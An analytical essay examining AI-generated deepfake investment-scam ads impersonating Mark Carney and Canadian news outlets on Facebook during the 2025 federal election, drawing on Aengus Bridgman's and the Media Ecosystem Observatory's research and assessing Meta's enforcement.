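# Aengus Bridgman on AI-generated deepfakes and scam ads in the 2025 Canadian federal election

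## The fake Carney videos and imitation news ads

During the campaign for Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025, Facebook users in Canada saw paid posts that looked like news from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), CTV and other outlets but led to fake investment platforms. Many of these ads used deepfakes, meaning video, audio or images in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they did not. The person was usually Mark Carney, the prime minister and Liberal leader. Aengus Bridgman, a researcher at McGill University in Montreal, directs the Media Ecosystem Observatory, the research group that tracked the ads through the campaign. He became the main researcher explaining them to the press.

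Patriquin's *Facebook is being flooded with deepfake news reports about Mark Carney* (2025) describes a three-minute video in which a fake CBC report by the anchor Rosemary Barton cuts to a fake episode of Joe Rogan's podcast. There, a fake Elon Musk accuses a fake Carney of lying about a nonexistent "passive income" scheme. CBC News' *Fake election news ads are luring people into investment schemes* (2025) describes a simpler version, made by altering footage of the January speech in which Carney entered the Liberal leadership race. In it, Carney appears to tell viewers that they need only invest $350, that the government has certified the product, and that "none of the investors will lose their money."

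### The campaign, the news ban and the Observatory

According to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025), Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January, Carney won the Liberal leadership on 9 March and became prime minister on 14 March, and the campaign began on 23 March. Carney's main opponent was the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. US tariffs and Donald Trump's talk of Canada as the "51st state" dominated the contest. Carney had been governor of both the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, which made him a plausible promoter of an investment product, but the scheme did not depend on him. Two weeks before the campaign, Got's *Crypto platform uses deepfakes, fake news* (2025) reported a version in which a fake CBC article claimed that Trudeau had responded to the tariffs by endorsing a digital currency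 program.

By then, real news had been missing from Facebook in Canada for more than a year and a half. Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023 to make Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pay publishers for news on their platforms. Meta responded that August by blocking news on both of its services for Canadian users. Australia had tried something similar and reached deals with the platforms after a news blackout there. In Canada, Meta conceded nothing and kept the ban, according to DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election*, an analysis by a digital forensics group in the Observatory's research network. Canadians still used Facebook for news, and nearly 57 per cent relied on it as a source of news and current affairs in an Observatory survey that Patriquin cites. The ban blocked the real CBC but not paid imitations of it, and the Observatory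 argues that less trustworthy content partly replaced the missing news.

Bridgman is an assistant professor (research) at McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy, according to *Aengus Bridgman*, his staff profile at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The Observatory is a joint venture of McGill and the University of Toronto. It grew out of the Digital Democracy Project, which monitored the 2019 federal election for the Max Bell School and a think tank, the Public Policy Forum, according to the centre's *Election and Referendum Monitoring*. It also coordinates the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which the Government of Canada created with $5.5 million. The federal government also helped pay for the election study by the Observatory, which asks that government for new rules on platforms.

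Three of the Observatory's publications contain most of the evidence. Bridgman co-wrote the two that appeared during the campaign. Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) described the scheme on 18 April in *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*. A week later, in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues (2025) tried to trace it and assessed Meta's response. The October 2025 report covers the whole election and treats the ads as an "information incident", the Observatory's term for an event that may damage the information environment. It grades incidents from level 0 (potential) to level 3 (major). Of the 35 it logged, only the scam ads and a wave of election fraud claims reached level 2, and none reached level 3.

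The team found the ads by scrolling Facebook from Canadian internet addresses, taking reports through a public tipline, and searching social media for keywords, since many users were posting warnings about the fakes. None of these methods produces a representative sample. Scrolling showed the researchers only what Facebook's algorithms picked for the accounts they used, a limit that Lavigne and colleagues acknowledge in the second report. Tips and keyword searches are biased towards fakes that people recognised, and an ad that fooled all its viewers would generate no tips.

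The Observatory had found more than 40 Facebook pages running the ads by 18 April, 83 by 25 April and 100 by the end of the campaign. These counts are minimums, and the operation itself may not have grown that fast. Lavigne and colleagues suggest that part of the rise came from Meta removing pages somewhat faster than before, so the researchers kept finding replacements instead of the same pages.

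### From a Facebook page to a first payment

Each ad had to run from a page, which the operators either created or stole. The Observatory examined the pages still online in the last week of the campaign. A large share dated from 2025, most of those from after the election call, and three quarters had fewer than ten followers. A majority either had names that combined "Canada", "Maple" or "North" with a word like "Podcast" or "Insider", or used a Canadian flag as their picture. Others seem to have followed no plan, such as Xtreme Pizza, Millenium Gaming and the page of a supposed private person called Edith Williams.

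The stolen pages had real owners. In *Scam political ads on Facebook take a dark turn*, Patriquin and Temperton (2025) traced one to La Tienda de las Pegatinas, a vinyl sticker firm in a small Spanish town. The firm said it knew of the "identity theft" and was waiting for an answer from Facebook. Another page had apparently belonged to a hotel in Phnom Penh. The Observatory also lists the page of Renitta Shannon, a former state representative in the US. An established page has a history and followers that a new page lacks.

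The page then bought an ad. Several pages advertised shoes alongside the fake news, which the Observatory thinks was probably an attempt to pass for ordinary shops. A user who clicked on the news ad left Facebook for an imitation of a news site, most often the CBC's. The article there usually claimed that a party leader had kept an investment platform secret and that the public had now found out. It linked to the platform, which went by many names, including CanFirst, Capstone, TrueNorth and Quantum AI. In December 2024, the Central Bank of Ireland had warned about Quantum AI's use of deepfakes and fake newspaper articles.

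The user filled in a contact form on the platform's site. CBC News found that the trading sites then asked for a minimum deposit, which a victim could make by entering credit card details or calling a representative. The first deposit was usually about $350. When CBC's reporters followed the links in one article at two different times, the links led to two different trading platforms.

### What AI made and what the operators copied

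A fake CBC article promoting an investment platform carried quotations calling Carney "an out-of-touch elite" who had "sold out Canada". It also attributed to Carney a line about Poilievre and Trump, that a person who worships Trump "will kneel before him, not stand up to him." Lavigne and colleagues matched the article to an opinion column in the Calgary Herald and found that the fake article's title, image style and quotations borrowed heavily from the original.

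Copying saves work and makes the fake harder to detect, because a suspicious reader who searched for the quotations would find them, or something close to them, in genuine coverage.

In a second case the operators copied the text of a real CBC report on questions about Carney's financial assets, made a deepfake from the video segment that the CBC had published with it on TikTok, and placed the deepfake in the fake article. Deepfakes also appeared in the ads themselves. By mid-April the Observatory had identified seven that showed Carney promoting the platforms, most in the style of a CBC or CTV broadcast. Since there were more than 40 pages, the operators seem to have spread a few videos widely rather than made a new one for each page. They also used AI to make still pictures of party leaders injured or under arrest, supposedly for revealing the secret. Patriquin and Temperton describe pictures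 of Jagmeet Singh, leader of the New Democratic Party, with a black eye, and of the Ontario premier, Doug Ford, with a split lip above the words "the tragic end of Doug Ford".

It is less clear how much of the text AI wrote. Patriquin and Temperton concluded that the text of the fake stories was entirely AI-generated, which conflicts with the Observatory's side-by-side comparisons. Patriquin and Temperton may have looked at different articles, or a language model may have reworked copied passages. The comparisons are stronger evidence because they identify the originals. The October report says only that the articles "sometimes" included plagiarised paragraphs, images and captions.

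The page design of the fake CBC articles required no AI. The Observatory found in their source code that the visuals, the layout and some of the text loaded from the same few web addresses. With a shared template, an operator who loses one site can very easily put the same article up on another.

### Political bait

The ads followed the news closely. CBC News found a fake article, dated 23 March, about federal tariff relief, two days after Carney had made a similar announcement. The ads focused on tariffs early in the campaign, on the leaders' debates in mid-April, and then on the results. Many headlines favoured the Liberals. One read "Breaking: Carney Destroys Poilievre's Argument in Seconds!", and others called Carney "Canada's next PM" before anyone had voted. Some pages used the Liberal logo.

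The Observatory nevertheless judges that the aim was money, and the timing supports this, since election propaganda would have little purpose months after the vote. The scheme was already running before the campaign. CBC News' *Fake CBC ads have flooded X with sketchy headlines* (2025) documented a January version on X that used Poilievre and Singh as endorsers. In the month after the vote, the Observatory found more than a hundred further pages, some of which worked King Charles's throne speech into the pitch. In August, Laprise (2025) reported sponsored Facebook posts in which a deepfake Carney asked for $355, and similar Carney ads had reached Pinterest by early 2026, according to The Tyee (2026).

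It is unclear why the ads leaned Liberal, and the Observatory leaves open whether the political turn was intentional. The simplest explanation may be commercial, since an endorsement from Carney is more persuasive to a reader who has just seen him win an argument. But the fake articles leaned Liberal less consistently than the headlines, and the one copied from the Calgary Herald repeated harsh attacks on him.

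### Cloaking, and whether Canada was singled out

Many of the sites used cloaking, showing the fake article to intended victims and a harmless page to everyone else. The Observatory tested this by opening the same link from different places. From a Canadian internet address, the link opened a false story about Singh. When the researchers routed their connection through the United States, Mexico, Argentina, France, Croatia and Hong Kong, it opened a 2015 article about a musical performance each time. Other sites showed American visitors pages on debt relief, fashion or nail appointments, nearly all built on one template. As a result, a moderator or automated system that checks the link from abroad finds nothing wrong with it. The pages behind the Pinterest ads used a cruder method and did not load outside Canada.

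Lavigne and colleagues reasoned that if the operators only wanted as many victims as possible, a visitor from Mexico would have seen a scam in Spanish and a visitor from France one in French. In the test, only whether the visitor was in Canada made a difference, so they concluded that the campaign might be "singling out Canada in particular".

This inference is weak. The links came from ads shown to Canadians, so hardly any potential victims would open them from Mexico. A foreign visitor is more likely to be a researcher or a reviewer, and a scammer would want to show that person a harmless page. The test would have given the same result if the operator were working through a list of countries, with separate ads and articles for each. The October report supports this possibility. It found the same pages spreading similar scams in several countries and took this as a sign of the scheme's "international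 nature". Cloaking shows that these links were meant for Canadians, but finding out whether Canadians were singled out would require looking for matching ads in other countries and opening their links from inside each one.

### Who ran the scheme

Nobody has publicly identified the operators. Of the pages the Observatory could still examine in late April, nearly 40 per cent listed no location and none listed Canada. The United States was the most common location listed, followed by Ukraine and Vietnam. Patriquin and Temperton also found Angola, Indonesia and Romania listed. Advertisers supply this information themselves and Meta does not verify it, so a scammer can enter any country. The sample also excludes pages Meta had already removed. Ownership records for the fake news sites did not identify the operators either, because they had registered the sites through services that conceal the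 owner's name.

The Observatory checked 14 web domains that hosted fake articles between 22 and 24 April and found that 11 answered from San Francisco or Los Angeles through Cloudflare, with the rest in Germany and the Netherlands. The California locations mostly show that the operators used Cloudflare, an intermediary for a great many ordinary websites. A visitor's browser connects to one of Cloudflare's machines, which can fetch the page from the customer's own server and pass it along. Someone who looks up the site's address finds Cloudflare, not the server behind it or the person renting that server. The October report repeats that most of the addresses "originated from California" without this caveat, and a reader could easily take it for a clue about the operators.

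Some of the evidence points towards Russia. CBC News traced the January ads on X from internet addresses registered to a firm in Barrie, Ontario, which leased them out through a Texas company, to a server in the Netherlands that had been in the Moscow area until the previous October. A name server, the machine that directs visitors to a site, still traced to St Petersburg. During the campaign, Patriquin and Temperton found Cyrillic text in the code of some fake CBC pages. Reset Tech, a research group that studies digital threats, told them this suggested "possible Russian involvement" and tied some of the scams to a firm that it attributes to Russian-speaking fraudsters in eastern Europe. The Observatory's October report mentions "some evidence" of a Russian role and links to these two news investigations. They give reason to suspect that Russian-speaking criminals were behind part of the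 scheme, but they don't show that the Russian state was involved. Other languages also use Cyrillic, and CBC cautioned that Russian infrastructure does not mean the scammers are Russian. DFRLab also found no confirmation that Russia ran the campaign.

The Observatory also asked whether the pages it had found belonged to a much larger network. Reset Tech had described networks totalling an estimated 3.8 million Facebook pages, with few followers and generic names, that stay inactive until someone uses them. The 83 Canadian pages fitted that general description. They also shared profile pictures, ran identical ads and had names that reused the same few words ("25k Podcast", "25k Podcast CA"), which suggests some automation. But Reset Tech had identified its networks by their naming patterns, such as an adjective followed by a short code, and none of the 83 matched. Lavigne and colleagues called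 the evidence inconclusive because the same people might have changed their habits, or different people might have found the same loopholes. By October the Observatory was citing the same Reset Tech study for the view that its 100 pages were probably the "tip of the iceberg", though its account of the scam describes no new match.

Even a match would not have settled who was responsible. In an earlier investigation, *Vast Networks of Fake Accounts Raise Questions About Meta's Compliance*, Reset Tech judged that such networks probably exist for commercial purposes. It had seen their pages used for pro-Kremlin advertising as well as for scams. If the pages are for hire, finding their maker would not identify the customer.

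## Bridgman's case against the platforms

No one had identified the scheme's operators, so the only party anyone could name was the company that sold them advertising space. In interviews between 31 March and 25 April 2025, Bridgman criticised several platforms, Meta most of all.

### From missing data to paid fakes

Three of the interviews came out on 31 March, more than two weeks before the Observatory's first report on the scam ads, and dealt with the platforms in general. Bridgman told the Montreal Gazette that geopolitical change, weaker safeguards on the main platforms and generative AI had transformed the threat from fake news and deepfakes, according to McGill University's *How disinformation, fake news and foreign interference threaten Canadian election* (2025).

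He also discussed the platforms with the law professor Michael Geist in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 230* (Geist, 2025), released the same day. Lowey (2025) wrote up his remarks for Research Money on 23 April in *Beware of rampant and disguised misinformation on social media platforms*. Bridgman's main complaint was that researchers could no longer see what was happening. Compared with the 2021 election, he said, Facebook had no election integrity initiative, no well-resourced safety team and no data access for researchers. The first claim is too strong, since Meta had announced some election measures in March, including voting reminders with Elections Canada. Manipulation had also become cheap. Ten thousand bots cost about $2,000, and anyone could buy an old Facebook group with 50,000 members and repurpose it. One group that wanted Canada to become the 51st state had begun as a buy-and-sell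 group in Hamilton, Ontario.

The third interview was about Canada Proud, a conservative advocacy group. Temperton (2025) found in *Canada Proud is dominating Facebook ahead of the election* that the group had published 31 of the 50 most-viewed Facebook posts mentioning Carney in the previous week. These were ordinary posts by a real organisation, not ads or imitations of the news. Bridgman attributed the group's reach partly to the news ban, which had left such groups with almost no competition.

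Bridgman began discussing the scam ads in interviews in the second half of April. On 18 April he told The Guardian that fake headlines, fraudulent ads and deepfakes were increasingly shaping what Canadians learned about politics on Facebook, and he called for stronger and more consistent action from Meta, according to McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025). Three days later, he again discussed Canada Proud and the news ban with The New York Times. McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on Canada’s Online News Ban* (2025) summarises his view that Canadians were seeing more AI-made fake news and fewer differing opinions.

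The Guardian also paraphrased Bridgman as saying that most of the content was meant as humour. That is wrong as a description of the scam ads, which were mainly meant to make money, according to the Observatory's report of the same day. He may have been talking about AI-generated political content in general, much of which consists of memes.

### The argument in premises

In its strongest form, the case against Meta runs as follows:

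1. An ad is content that someone pays a platform to show.
2. A Canadian broadcaster would refuse an ad in which a fake prime minister guarantees investment returns, because it would breach Canadian advertising standards.
3. Facebook ran such ads during an election, on a service that blocks real news.

Conclusion: Meta is responsible for more than failing to police its users.

The payments in the first premise could be small. Lavigne and colleagues found that one page, Money Mindset, used the CBC/Radio-Canada logo and spent about $1,000 on five French-language ads. One of the ads, which featured a deepfake of Carney, cost between US$300 and US$399.

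This premise also resolves an apparent contradiction in Bridgman's position. On the podcast he said that "policing speech doesn't really work", because moderation drives people to other platforms, where they form more insular communities and may become more extreme. Less than three weeks later he co-wrote a report that called for much stronger moderation of ads. The two views are compatible if the first applies to users' posts and the second to paid ads. A user whose posts Facebook removes can take an audience elsewhere, but a scammer with a ten-follower page has no audience to take, and refusing the ad suppresses nobody's opinion. Bridgman's case depends on this distinction, but he doesn't draw it in the remarks Lowey quotes, which are about "any content moderation".

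The comparison with television is a response to the defence that a platform only carries what other people say. Television networks also carry commercials they did not make, and they are still responsible for what they air. But a network sells a limited number of slots, so its staff can watch every commercial beforehand. Meta sells far too many ads for that. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding what standard an ad should meet than for showing how Meta could enforce it. Bridgman's side can reply that Meta chooses to sell that many ads, and that a company that profits from doing so should pay to check them.

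The third premise makes the offence worse, but the conclusion does not depend on it. An ad in which a fake Carney guarantees returns would be just as unacceptable outside an election, on a Facebook full of real CBC reports. The conclusion does depend on an unstated assumption that Meta could reasonably have recognised the ads as scams. If nobody could have told them from honest ones, taking money for them would be bad luck rather than negligence. The Observatory considered recognition easy, and in its second report called the platforms' reactive approach "unconscionable".

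Bridgman went further on 25 April, when he told The Canadian Press that "Meta has somehow decided that this is OK." Taken literally, that is unfair, because Meta's rules prohibited these ads and it took many of them down. Bridgman could defend the narrower claim that Meta chose to sell ads under a system that let these ones through, and kept doing so after it knew about the problem.

### What "dystopian" referred to

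In the same interview, which appears in full in CHCH's *‘It feels dystopian:’ AI-generated content about election flooded online news void*, Bridgman said of the situation on Facebook, "It feels 'Black Mirror'-esque, it feels dystopian," referring to the television series about frightening uses of technology. Meta had blocked real news on the platform and was not properly moderating what replaced it. Without news there, he said, "AI was pretending to be news."

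In the same interview, he said there was no evidence so far that the fakes had fooled voters. According to the article's opening sentence, the Observatory called this the most "dystopian" campaign the country had ever seen, but Bridgman isn't quoted making that comparison.

### Did the news ban make room for the fakes?

The claim that the ban left a gap for the fakes to fill is the part of the case most open to dispute, though a good deal of evidence supports it. More than half of Canadians still used Facebook for politics and current affairs, but Bridgman said on the podcast that only about 25 per cent knew of the ban.

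The ban removed several ordinary defences against a fake, while most users remained unaware that anything had changed. People who know about the ban have a simple way to recognise the scam ads, because a CBC report shouldn't appear in a Canadian Facebook feed. To everyone else, a CBC logo on Facebook looks normal. They also can't compare the imitation with a genuine report next to it, and the CBC can't use its own Facebook page to warn them.

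Taylor Owen, the founding director of the McGill centre that lists Bridgman on its staff, made a similar argument to Marketplace (2025), an American radio program. He attributed the spread of AI-generated fakes of politicians partly to the ban and partly to Meta's cuts to content moderation. If both contributed, the fakes alone cannot show how much of the spread was due to the ban.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that scammers did not need the news ban. Similar ads ran in January on X, which does not block news. DFRLab notes that Quantum AI, one of the fake platforms, had already targeted Australia and the United Kingdom, where Facebook users can see news. The later ads that The Tyee reported ran on Pinterest, which Meta does not own.

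Bridgman's own later work also complicates the claim. Paquet and Bridgman (2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that published AI-fabricated stories about politics, celebrities and sports. The network reached users in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe as well as Canada. Its business was different, since its operators earned money from advertising on fabricated-news websites rather than from investment fraud, but it shows that fake news can flourish on Facebook where real news is not banned.

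The gap was also narrower than "news void" implies. Bridgman told The Canadian Press that more Canadians were going to legitimate news organisations' websites for election information than in previous elections. In *Like it or Not*, a study Bridgman co-wrote, Davla, Ross and colleagues (2025) found that the CBC, CTV and Global News kept their total online engagement after the ban by moving to TikTok, whose share of that engagement rose from 4.6 per cent in January 2022 to 73.5 per cent in July 2024. So the outlets that scammers imitated most were among those that coped best with the ban. This only partly answers Bridgman, since the people who follow the CBC on TikTok or visit its website may not be the ones who rely on Facebook.

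Canada Proud's posts compete with other posts for space in the feed, so removing news outlets plausibly helps them. Scammers, however, buy their place in the feed and would get it whether or not the CBC was there. The absence of news outlets therefore explains Canada Proud's success much better than the number of scam ads.

The ban could still have made each ad more effective, because users are easier to fool when they have nothing to compare an ad with. Testing this would require click rates for matching ads in Canada and in a country without a ban, which Meta does not publish. Until those figures are available, the reasonable position is that the ban probably made the fakes more convincing but did not cause them.

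### Less familiar candidates

Deepfakes are more dangerous for little-known candidates than for someone like Carney. Canadians could see and hear the real Carney every day during the campaign, so a viewer who doubted a video could compare its voice, manner and promises with his. A national newsroom would also quickly notice a fake. Most voters have never heard their local candidates speak, so they would have nothing to compare a fake with, and there might be no reporter to check it.

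Here the ban may do more damage than it did in the Carney case. Davla and colleagues found that smaller local outlets, unlike the big national ones, had failed to move their audiences elsewhere and were getting less than half their previous engagement. These outlets are the most likely to cover a local candidate and correct a fake.

The investment scheme is not evidence that deepfake attacks on local candidates are coming. Its operators wanted a face that people would recognise and trust with their money, so an obscure candidate would have been useless to them. A deepfake of a local candidate would more likely come from someone who wanted to change the result. It would also need to reach only one district's voters, which might make it harder for a national monitoring project to find. For both reasons, people's success in spotting fake Carneys is a poor guide to how they would handle a fake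 of a candidate they hardly know.

### The WeChat operation

The Observatory and its partners were much calmer about a foreign operation that the federal government exposed during the same campaign. On 7 April the government's Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections Task Force reported an information operation on the Chinese platform WeChat, according to the Government of Canada's *Update on Canada’s Actions to Protect General Election 45* (2025). It involved Youli-Youmian, WeChat's most popular news account, which the government linked to a Chinese Communist Party commission. Some posts praised Carney as a "rock-star economist" who was tough on Trump, and others were negative. Lowey reports that they received up to three million views.

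In *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025), the Government of Canada judged the activity inauthentic, coordinated and manipulative in its aim. Reuters reported that the government also said the activity would not affect the course of the election. Investigators in the Observatory's research network then looked at the account's public posts and found that Canada was one of several countries it covered, and that its posts about Canada were fewer and drew less engagement than those about the United States or Ukraine.

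The investigators' finding does not refute the task force, which claimed there was hidden coordination in how posts spread. An account can post little about Canada and still have help spreading what it does post. But the finding does bear on how much the operation mattered. In its October report, the Media Ecosystem Observatory graded the WeChat case as minor (level 1), one level below the scam ads. Patriquin reported that the ads had also led the network to raise its threat level for the first time in the campaign.

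The ranking is defensible because the WeChat posts were aimed at Chinese-speaking communities, while the ads ran on the country's most popular social media platform. It also fits Bridgman's emphasis on what platforms sell, since the ads required only a page and a few hundred dollars, not the backing of a foreign state.

The episode was a difficult test of another of his demands, that the government tell Canadians more about interference. He had made it on the podcast a week before the announcement, arguing that secrecy lets false information flourish. The announcement was the task force's first public disclosure of foreign interference during a campaign. Two Conservative MPs, Michael Chong and Michael Cooper, then suggested that China was spreading pro-Liberal content to help elect Carney, although the task force had found narratives both for and against him.

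## Whether Meta could have stopped the ads

Meta spokesperson Julia Perreira told Patriquin and Temperton that the company's policies forbid ads that try to scam people or impersonate people and brands. She called fraudsters' use of elections "an ongoing industry-wide challenge", and similar ads also ran on X and YouTube. Meta says it has about 40,000 people working on safety and security and has invested more than US$30 billion in that work.

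The staffing and spending figures cover the whole world and many kinds of harm, so they are weak evidence of how well Meta checked ads in Canada. The point about adaptation is stronger, because the operators replaced lost pages within a day, re-edited their videos and hid their websites from reviewers abroad. No filter would have caught every ad, but Meta's critics need only show that it neglected measures that would have stopped many of them. In its October report, the Media Ecosystem Observatory called Meta's enforcement "largely reactive and intermittent".

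Meta's rules also may not have covered such ads as clearly as Perreira suggested. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in an article that appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one document, in April, the month of the election, Meta employees found an account that posed as Canada's prime minister and had run US$250,000 of crypto scam ads, and Meta's rules at the time would not have caught it. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the company removed the ads for other reasons. The account may have had nothing to do with the fake CBC ads, and Reuters doesn't report who saw the account's ads. But a general ban on impersonation can be much broader than the detailed rules that reviewers apply. In Singapore, Meta staff found that only 23 per cent of 146 scams on a police list broke the letter of the company's policies.

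### How many pages Meta removed

By 16 April Meta had disabled about 40 per cent of the roughly 40 pages the Observatory had found. On 24 April the share of 83 pages that had been removed rose from 41 per cent in the morning to 55 per cent by the end of the day. Meta removed about a dozen pages that day, so it was clearly acting on reports. When the campaign ended, more than a third of the 100 known pages were still up.

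These figures don't measure what share of the operation Meta stopped. They leave out any page Meta blocked before its first ad ran, and count a page that lasted an hour the same as one that lasted a week. Money Mindset, the page with the Radio-Canada logo, ran its ads for only one to four hours each, and one of them still got more than 5,000 impressions. A better measure would be how often each ad appeared before Meta removed it, which only Meta can calculate.

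Removal also did little to stop the same material from coming back. Patriquin and Temperton described a fake CTV report in which altered versions of Elon Musk and Carney promoted a crypto scam. Facebook took it down, but a near-identical ad appeared soon after. The CBC told them it regularly asked Meta and other companies to remove such ads, but "the problem persists". The CBC had also raised the problem with the Competition Bureau, the federal agency that investigates deceptive marketing. The bureau would not say whether it was investigating Meta.

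### Self-declaration and the Ad Library

Meta applies extra rules to ads about social issues, elections or politics. It checks the advertiser's identity, publishes audience figures in its Ad Library, and requires the advertiser to disclose AI-generated or altered media, which then gets a "digitally created" label. But it relies on advertisers to say that an ad is political, and most of the scammers did not, which let them avoid all of these rules. The AI disclosure rule would have been weak even without this loophole, because scammers whose fraud depends on a video looking real have little reason to label it as altered.

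The same false answer made the scheme harder to study. The Ad Library gives no audience figures for non-political ads and drops them when Meta takes them down, so as Meta got better at removing the ads, outsiders had less evidence of how many there had been. Lavigne and colleagues also saw ads on Facebook that did not appear in the library, although some had been running for more than a day.

Money Mindset's ads had a political label. The Observatory says the scam ads it found in the library were not self-declared as political, so Meta may have added the label itself. If so, Meta's systems could recognise some undeclared political ads, but only after the ads had started running.

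Later reporting gives another reason for caution about the library. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff worked out which searches Japanese users ran to find scam ads, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. One stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists." Stone replied that Meta removed the ads from its platforms too, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer overall. That is true of the deleted ads, but if staff concentrate on the searches that outsiders run, the results will look cleaner than the platform is. Meta used the tactic in several other markets, including the United States and Australia. Reuters doesn't list Canada among them, so its report isn't evidence that Meta cleaned up the results the Observatory saw.

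### Recognising a video that Meta had already removed

Lavigne and colleagues describe three ways Meta could deal with a known fake. It could delete the exact copy, but this would not stop someone from uploading it again. It could compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and block any upload with the same hash. Or it could use AI to search for uploads that resemble the fake. They consider hash matching fragile because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

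The smallest change to a file scrambles its cryptographic hash, but perceptual hashes are designed to match images that look alike. In 2019, Facebook published a perceptual hash for images, PDQ, and one for video, TMK+PDQF. PDQ shrinks a picture to a small grid, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as 256 bits. Software then counts how many bits differ between two pictures' hashes and treats a small number, typically about 30 or fewer, as a match. Changing one pixel would flip very few bits or none.

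But the operators changed more than a pixel. The Observatory found versions of one fake CBC broadcast on 10, 11, 13 and 16 April, and of one fake CTV broadcast on 10, 11 and 22 April, with edits such as a zoom or added wide-screen bands. These edits move the picture within the frame, which perceptual hashing handles much less well than compression or resizing, so it might have missed these videos too. Some were versions of deepfakes that Meta said it had taken down, so Meta's matching failed, but the Observatory could not see which method Meta was using.

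Software can deal with such edits by cropping off the bands before computing the hash or by comparing several crops of each frame. In 2020 Facebook also described a neural network, SimSearchNet, that recognises near-duplicates of images. But because the operators made some deepfakes from genuine footage, matching loose enough to catch every variant of a fake might also catch the real speech in a party's own ad. Meta could handle this by having a person check each match before the ad runs, which would delay an honest advertiser by a few hours.

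Of the measures the Observatory proposed, this is the one Meta has the least excuse for neglecting, because it only required Meta to recognise ads it had already judged to be scams.

### The test with a small vision model

The Observatory also tested whether software could replace self-declaration. Its researchers took 90 screenshots, labelled each as political or not, and gave them to LLaVA 7B, a freely available AI model that answers questions about images and can run on a laptop. They ran each image through the model three times and required two of the three answers to agree. They wrote the script in less than an hour. They reported scores of 94 per cent for political content, with three misses, and 90 per cent for politicians' likenesses, with seven misses.

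Lavigne and colleagues do not explain exactly what the percentages measure, but they are probably the share of all 90 screenshots that the model classified correctly. On that reading, the model made five mistakes about political content (three misses and two false alarms) and nine about likenesses (seven misses and two false alarms). If the percentages were instead the share of ads in each category that the model caught, three misses would imply about 50 political ads, and seven misses would imply about 70 ads showing a politician. That would be odd, since an ad that shows a politician would presumably count as political.

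The false-alarm rate is unknown because the researchers report two false alarms but don't say how many of the screenshots were non-political. The rate would be 5 per cent if there were 40 and 20 per cent if there were 10. Most ads on Facebook are for ordinary products, so the false-alarm rate matters more than any other figure. At 5 per cent, the model would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million ordinary ads. Asking the model three times doesn't help much, because a model that mistakes an actor for a politician will probably do so each time.

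Detecting political ads is also different from detecting fraudulent ones. A genuine Liberal ad with Carney's face would trigger both tests, while the same investment scam with an invented doctor would trigger neither. The test does support a modest proposal: if the software detects a politician in an ad that the advertiser has not declared political, Meta could hold the ad until the advertiser passes the identity check. A false alarm would delay the ad rather than ban it. Meta should also be able to beat the 94 per cent, because it has much stronger models than one that runs on a laptop.

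The Observatory also recommended at least flagging ads that use a news outlet's name or logo but link to another site. Meta must already keep some list of Canadian outlets to block their news, so it had names and web addresses to check ads against. Cloaking would not defeat this check because it changes what a page shows, not its address.

### Checking who the advertisers are

If Meta had checked the identity of every advertiser, it would not have needed to sort political ads from the rest. According to the documents in the Carrier Management article, Meta could introduce such checks in any country in less than six weeks. The Canadian campaign lasted just over five weeks, so Meta would have been too late if it had started when the campaign began. It would have had enough time if it had started when Trudeau announced his resignation, more than two months earlier, which made an election likely.

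By then, Google had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers, and an internal Meta review from April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Both points weaken the defence that scam ads are an industry-wide problem.

It is less clear how many of the ads these checks would have stopped. In Meta's own tests in places that required the checks, including Taiwan and Singapore, scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29 per cent. Taiwan's government reports that over the past year investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent and identity impersonation by 94 per cent. But Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system, set up a portal for public reports, and threatened Meta with a fine of US$180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan.

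The 29 per cent figure is the better guide to what identity checks do alone, and Taiwan's figures suggest how much more a government might achieve with penalties and monitoring. Identity checks can also fail when a scammer hijacks the page of an advertiser who has already passed them, and the Canadian scheme used hijacked pages.

Meta also found that its system showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often to users in other countries. This would have been less of a problem with the Canadian ads, because a fake endorsement from Carney would be of little use in Brazil. The operators could still have spent the money on different fakes elsewhere.

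### Whether Meta profits from the scams

The Observatory says in the title of its first report that platforms "profit from scams". This is true in the simplest sense, since Meta sold the ads. The Observatory estimated from the ads with a political label that the operators spent tens of thousands of dollars or more during the campaign. That is trivial for a company that had US$164.5 billion in revenue in 2024, and nobody has shown that Meta left these particular ads up for the money.

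The more serious claim is that Meta tolerates fraud in general because it earns revenue from it. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its annual revenue, or US$16 billion, according to the documents that Reuters obtained. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not provide a corrected one. Another document put annual revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud at about US$7 billion. Both figures are revenue, not profit, and the larger one also includes ads for things like illegal casinos.

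Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but had to pay more to win an ad auction. Stone said the surcharge was meant to make them less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. His account counts against the idea that Meta designed the surcharge to make money from fraud, but Meta still kept taking money from advertisers it believed were probably scammers.

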